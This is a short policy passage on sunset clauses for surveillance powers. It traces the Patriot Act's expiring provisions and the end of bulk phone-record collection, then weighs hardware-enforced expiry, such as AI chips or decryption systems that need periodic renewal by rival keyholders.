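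In principle, expiry dates provide the way to take powers back that Tabarrok demands. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act and set sixteen of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. The government used one of the other two to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Edward Snowden's leaks exposed the programme, Congress ended the bulk collection, and the power lapsed in 2020. The expiry dates were of some use because they forced legislators to vote again, but legislators voted to keep most of the powers.

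Such a date would be stronger if the equipment enforced it. Buterin has proposed AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies sign a new permission every week. A monitoring system could similarly lose its ability to decrypt recordings each year unless rival keyholders renewed it. A government that wanted to keep the system would then need the keyholders to agree, not just fail to stop it. The government could still secretly build a second system during the year. And if the keyholders quarrelled and let the first system lapse while the danger remained, an attacker would know the date when it could no longer decrypt recordings.
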